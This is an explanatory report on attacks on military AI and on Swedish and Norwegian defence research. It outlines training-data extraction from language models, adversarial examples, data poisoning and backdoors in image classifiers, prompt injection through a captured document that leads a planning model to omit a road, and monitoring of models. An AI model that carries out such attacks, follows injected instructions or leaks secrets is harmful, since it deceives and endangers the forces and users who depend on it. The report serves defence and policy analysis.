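A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The loss is the same as for a classifier. Most text has patterns that help the model predict it. A secret often has none. Suppose a training document contains the words "the depot is at grid reference" followed by eight digits. A model that knows only that digits come next can give each one a probability of 10 per cent:

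loss = 8 × −ln(0.10) ≈ 18.4

No rule of grammar or geography will bring that down. The only way to reduce the loss is to store the digits. If the model does so and gives each correct digit 99 per cent, the loss almost disappears:

loss = 8 × −ln(0.99) ≈ 0.08

The chance that the model will produce all eight digits correctly has risen from one in 100 million to about 92 per cent. Anyone who types the opening words may then get the rest. A model memorises only some of its training data, and it is more likely to memorise a passage that occurs many times, because each repetition pushes the weights in the same direction.

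An attacker usually does not know the opening words, and language models also make things up, such as grid references that look just like real ones. Carlini and colleagues dealt with both problems in a 2021 attack on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They generated a great deal of text with it and picked out passages to which it assigned a much higher probability than a smaller model did, which suggests memorisation rather than general knowledge of the language. They recovered hundreds of passages word for word, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some of these passages had appeared in only one training document.

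A public chatbot can reveal a Swedish military secret in this way only if the secret was in its training data. The danger is greater when an armed force trains a model on its own documents, as it might for a planning tool like the one FOI has built. A model can also leak documents it never trained on. Many systems look up relevant files and add them to the user's question, so a user may be able to get the model to repeat a file they have no right to see. Developers can prevent this by checking the user's permissions before the system fetches anything. There is no such simple fix for secrets in the weights, because all users share the same weights.

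### Signs of use outside the laboratory

According to ETN, the FOI researchers saw few signs that anyone was using the attacks they had studied, but feared that this would change as AI systems became more common. This has begun to change for text. INSS describes how the Pravda network, a group of Russia-linked sites, placed manipulated content in open sources, including several language editions of Wikipedia. From there, the content may enter the training data of language models or reach users when a chatbot looks something up. The operation aims to spread a political message, which is much easier than making a particular classifier miss a tank.

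Evidence on military classifiers still comes mainly from experiments. *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025), an announcement from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, notes that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with complete control of the data and access to the inside of the model. That applies to both the TNO study and the minivan. Smith and Ingram (2025), of the American national laboratory Sandia, report in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that attackers increasingly aim to manipulate what AI systems produce. They think ordinary break-ins are often more practical for this than the methods in academic papers.

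A lack of known poisoning attacks is weak evidence that nobody has tried one. A well-designed attack has no visible effect during normal testing, and an armed force that found one in its own systems would have good reason to keep it secret. An opponent with a working backdoor in a tank classifier would also gain little by using it in peacetime, when the owner would have time to find the fault and train a new model.

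## What FOI advises and what Swedish authorities have done

FOI's main published advice on protecting military AI is in the 2018 paper and the 2019 talk that presented the minivan. Svenmarck and colleagues found no complete defence, so they advised following the research for better ones. Until then, they wrote, outsiders should have as little access as possible to the models and the techniques that defend them. They also called for a thorough analysis of how much military users need to understand about an AI system's decisions. Military requirements may differ from civilian ones in risk, data quality and law, and some kinds of transparency may not suit military use.

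In a May 2019 talk, Brynielsson urged defence organisations to apply civilian research and deal with the vulnerabilities that come with it. An open question was whether an image sensor could "learn about the bad" and so avoid it, which is the idea behind adversarial training. Brynielsson also proposed countering vulnerabilities through transparency, by having systems explain their answers.

FOI gave this advice before its tests with tank images and ChatGPT-style models. ETN's article on those tests contains no recommendations.

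### Keeping models secret

Secrecy works best against an attacker who needs the model's weights or its answers. The minivan attack required the weights. Without them, an attacker who can submit pictures and see the probabilities can still estimate the gradient, by changing one colour value at a time and noting how the answer shifts. For a picture of 299 by 299 pixels and the 15 steps that FOI used, this takes about

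268,203 × 15 ≈ 4 million queries

or 47 days at one query a second. Better methods need far fewer, but often still hundreds or thousands of nearly identical pictures, which the system's owner could notice and block. An opponent usually can't query a classifier aboard a drone at all without capturing the drone.

Other attacks need no access to the target network. An attacker with suitable pictures can design the alteration on a stand-in network without querying the target. Secrecy offers even less protection against poisoning, because the developer unknowingly collects the saboteur's pictures for training.

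FOI's advice on secrecy also conflicts with its advice on scarce data. Svenmarck and colleagues recommend adapting pre-trained models, and the best-known ones are public. Suppose a developer downloads Inception-v3 and trains only a new last layer, for tanks, cars and trucks. That layer receives 2,048 numbers, so it has 2,048 weights and one constant for each class:

3 × (2,048 + 1) = 6,147

The other layers have about 22 million weights, which anyone can download. An opponent who guesses the right network lacks only about 0.03 per cent of its weights. Retraining every layer would change more of them, but this typically takes more data than an armed force has.

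Hiding the defence also makes it harder for outside researchers to find its flaws. FOI listed four defences, and outside researchers broke three of them after the inventors had published them. A secret defence may have flaws just as serious, and its owner might discover them only in a war. Armed forces can reduce this risk by giving their own testers full access to both the model and the defence.

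Svenmarck and colleagues offered secrecy as a stopgap, and it is a sensible one. But eight years later the defences are still incomplete, and an opponent has more chances to learn about a system the longer it is in service.

### Explanations as a defence

A common kind of explanation highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced the classifier, which can show that it is right for the wrong reason. In 2016, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 students who saw its answers, ten trusted it. After they also saw explanations that highlighted the snow, only three did. A tank classifier that has learned to recognise a muddy training ground would have the same fault, and its developers could find it with the same kind of explanation.

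Some ways of calculating the highlights are misleading. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the score would change if each input changed slightly. Take an invented tank detector in which each feature counts as 1 if it is visible and 0 if it is hidden:

score = 3 × barrel + 2 × tracks

If a barn hides the barrel, the score is 2, all from the tracks. Sensitivity analysis still ranks the barrel first, because uncovering it would add 3. Svenmarck and colleagues describe the same problem in image classifiers, where the method may highlight the hidden parts of an object instead of the visible ones. They say another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, avoids this problem by also taking into account which features are present. In the example, it would give the barrel 3 × 0 = 0 and the tracks 2 × 1 = 2.

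An attacker can also manipulate the explanation. Amirata Ghorbani, Abubakar Abid and James Zou showed in 2017 that tiny changes to a picture could move the highlights while the predicted class stayed the same. In 2019, Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues made the highlights take any shape they chose, including a line of text about the manipulation. Explanations are therefore more reliable for finding accidental faults than for catching an opponent who knows the defender uses them. Brynielsson's talk illustrated the idea with two answers, "tiger" at 90 per cent and "hen" at 50, but included no test against an attacker.

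Highlights would probably have done little to reveal the poisoning that FOI tested. If false labels have trained a network to classify a certain tank as a car, the highlights may still fall correctly on the tank, and only someone who already knows that it is a tank will notice the error. A backdoor trigger should be easier to spot, but only in pictures that contain it, and the developer may have no such pictures.

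Transparency can also undermine secrecy. Sensitivity analysis, which helps explain a model's output, often uses the gradient with respect to the image, and an attacker needs that same gradient to design an adversarial example. An armed force can show such explanations to its own staff, but it would be unwise to give them to everyone who can query the system.

FOI was right to ask what military users need, because a developer looking for faults has more time than an officer in the field. Svenmarck and colleagues cite social science findings that people want to know why a system gave one answer instead of another, and prefer one or two causes to a full list. A short explanation is quicker to read but omits more of what an attacker might have changed.

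### A planning tool in officers' hands

Officers who tried FOI's language model for planning under time pressure found it burdensome to check its answers. According to Nordic Defence Sector, FOI ran the first study at the specialist officer training programme in Halmstad and the second on the Army Tactical Course in Skövde, with 71 participants in all. The researchers used surveys, observations and focus group interviews.

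The tool was good at quickly searching and summarising orders, manuals and regulations, and several participants found it useful for trying out ideas. But participants had difficulty writing effective instructions for it, and many felt that verifying its answers took too much time. It also handled maps and images badly. Zackarias Alenljung, a research engineer at FOI, said that future tools would have to be part of a digital command system with data from battlefield sensors. That should help with the maps, but it would also expose the language model to errors from the kind of image classifier that FOI has shown how to fool, so that a tank mislabelled as a car could end up in a plan.

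Nordic Defence Sector mentions no test of the tool's security, such as an attempt to mislead it or extract documents from it. It also does not report whether officers made better plans with the tool than without it. Swedish Defence University's *AI tested in military operational planning exercise* (2025) reports more creativity and less mental workload in a Swedish exercise, but adds that users need some technical understanding and must be willing to divide the work differently.

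FOI's researchers warned that the commercial language models in their study created risks for confidentiality and data security. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, inherently give attackers more ways into military systems, and that armed forces may have to keep their AI separate from commercial models. FOI's 2018 advice to limit outside access is hard to follow with a commercial model because the supplier also sells access to other customers. An opponent may be able to buy access to the same model and practise attacks on it.

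The researchers recommend careful human oversight and want officers to use the tool to complement their own planning. But many participants found oversight too slow, and officers who are short of time may well check the tool's output less.

### Norway's advice to treat the model as an insider

The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) advises users to plan for a model that misbehaves. At a meeting in Oslo on 10 November 2026, FFI researcher Johan Vik Mathisen called language models insider threats "in function, not in intention" (Rognsvåg, 2026, *FFI bruker KI, men anser dem som innsidetrusler*). Nobody can fully know what a model has learned, so poisoning may go unnoticed. Language models also do not separate the instructions they should follow from the data they should process. In a planning tool, a hidden instruction in a captured document could make the model leave a certain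 road out of its summary.

FFI advises isolating the model, giving it as little access as its task allows, controlling where information can flow and monitoring what it does. Mathisen said the most useful monitor at present is another language model, which makes mistakes but can alert a person.

Mathisen also stressed that a system is secure only if it behaves safely every time, since deleting a database once is enough to do great damage. For example, if an AI agent does something harmful in one of every 10,000 actions, and each action carries the same independent risk, the probability of at least one harmful action in 10,000 is

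1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63 per cent

FOI's 2018 advice restricts what outsiders can do to a model, whereas FFI's limits the damage the model can cause. FFI's approach suits language models that can change files or send messages. It would help less with a tank classifier, because the harm comes from the wrong label, which isolating the classifier does not correct.

FFI does not advise against using AI. Its research director, Trygve Sparr, said that maritime surveillance analysts used to manage about two satellite images a day, and that AI made it possible to analyse hundreds within minutes.

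### Swedish measures in 2025 and 2026

The Swedish government's 2026 assignments mainly concern AI as a tool for attacking and defending ordinary computer systems. On 9 July, the government told the National Defence Radio Establishment (FRA), the signals intelligence agency, to coordinate national work against AI-driven cyber threats. The decision, *Uppdrag till Försvarets radioanstalt att samordna och stärka samhällets arbete med cybersäkerhet* (Regeringen, 2026), also made FRA's National Cyber Security Centre the contact point for companies that build advanced AI models.

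In a second decision on 3 September, *Uppdrag till Försvarets radioanstalt och Försvarsmakten att analysera och påbörja utvecklingen av* (2026), the government told FRA to investigate an AI-supported national cybersecurity capability and start a pilot, with support from the Armed Forces. The pilot could, for example, use AI to look for weaknesses in public agencies and essential services. The government cited Britain's Cyber Shield, a plan to use autonomous and semi-autonomous AI systems against cyber threats. FRA has to do the work within its existing budget, with an interim report due on 30 October 2026 and a final one on 29 January 2027.

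A search for software flaws would not normally reveal a poisoned classifier, because poisoning corrupts the weights and can leave the program code faultless. The assignment could still protect military AI indirectly. An intruder who wants to alter a video feed before it reaches a classifier must first break into the camera or the network, and better ordinary security makes that harder.

Neither decision mentions FOI, and FOI is not among the agencies that received copies. In a broader assignment from the same summer, *Uppdrag om stärkt försvarsinnovation och snabb anpassning* (Regeringen, 2026), the government told the Armed Forces to work with FOI and other agencies on defence innovation and rapid adaptation. This does not show that FOI's research on attacks influenced the assignment.

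An EU action plan is more about the safety of AI models themselves. It proposes better ways to test advanced models before deployment and a secure test platform for critical sectors, according to *Meddelande om handlingsplan för cybersäkerhet och artificiell intelligens*, a memorandum from the Swedish Government Offices.

Swedish research organisations are working on the problems that FOI demonstrated. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, has worked on AI security since 2021. Its *Secure AI* lists manipulation, data poisoning and leaks from models among the programme's subjects. One project, LeakPro 2, uses privacy attacks to assess how much a model reveals about its training data. The programme also covers attacks that use AI. In April 2026, AI Sweden's Bobby Bridges and the director of the National Cyber Security Centre briefed nearly 1,000 people on Anthropic's Mythos Preview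 model as part of a warning about automated cyberattacks.

AI Sweden also wants a national centre for AI that can withstand attacks. AI Sweden's *The Swedish Center for Trusted and Resilient AI (STRAIC)* names defence among the sectors at risk and describes STRAIC as a pre-study, so the centre is not yet operating.

The Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research (SSF) is already funding a separate research centre, RESIST, with 60 million kronor. The money comes from a programme that aims to keep the main parts of an AI system working even after an attacker has got in. Linköping University's *RESIST* presents the centre as a service to Swedish industry and society.
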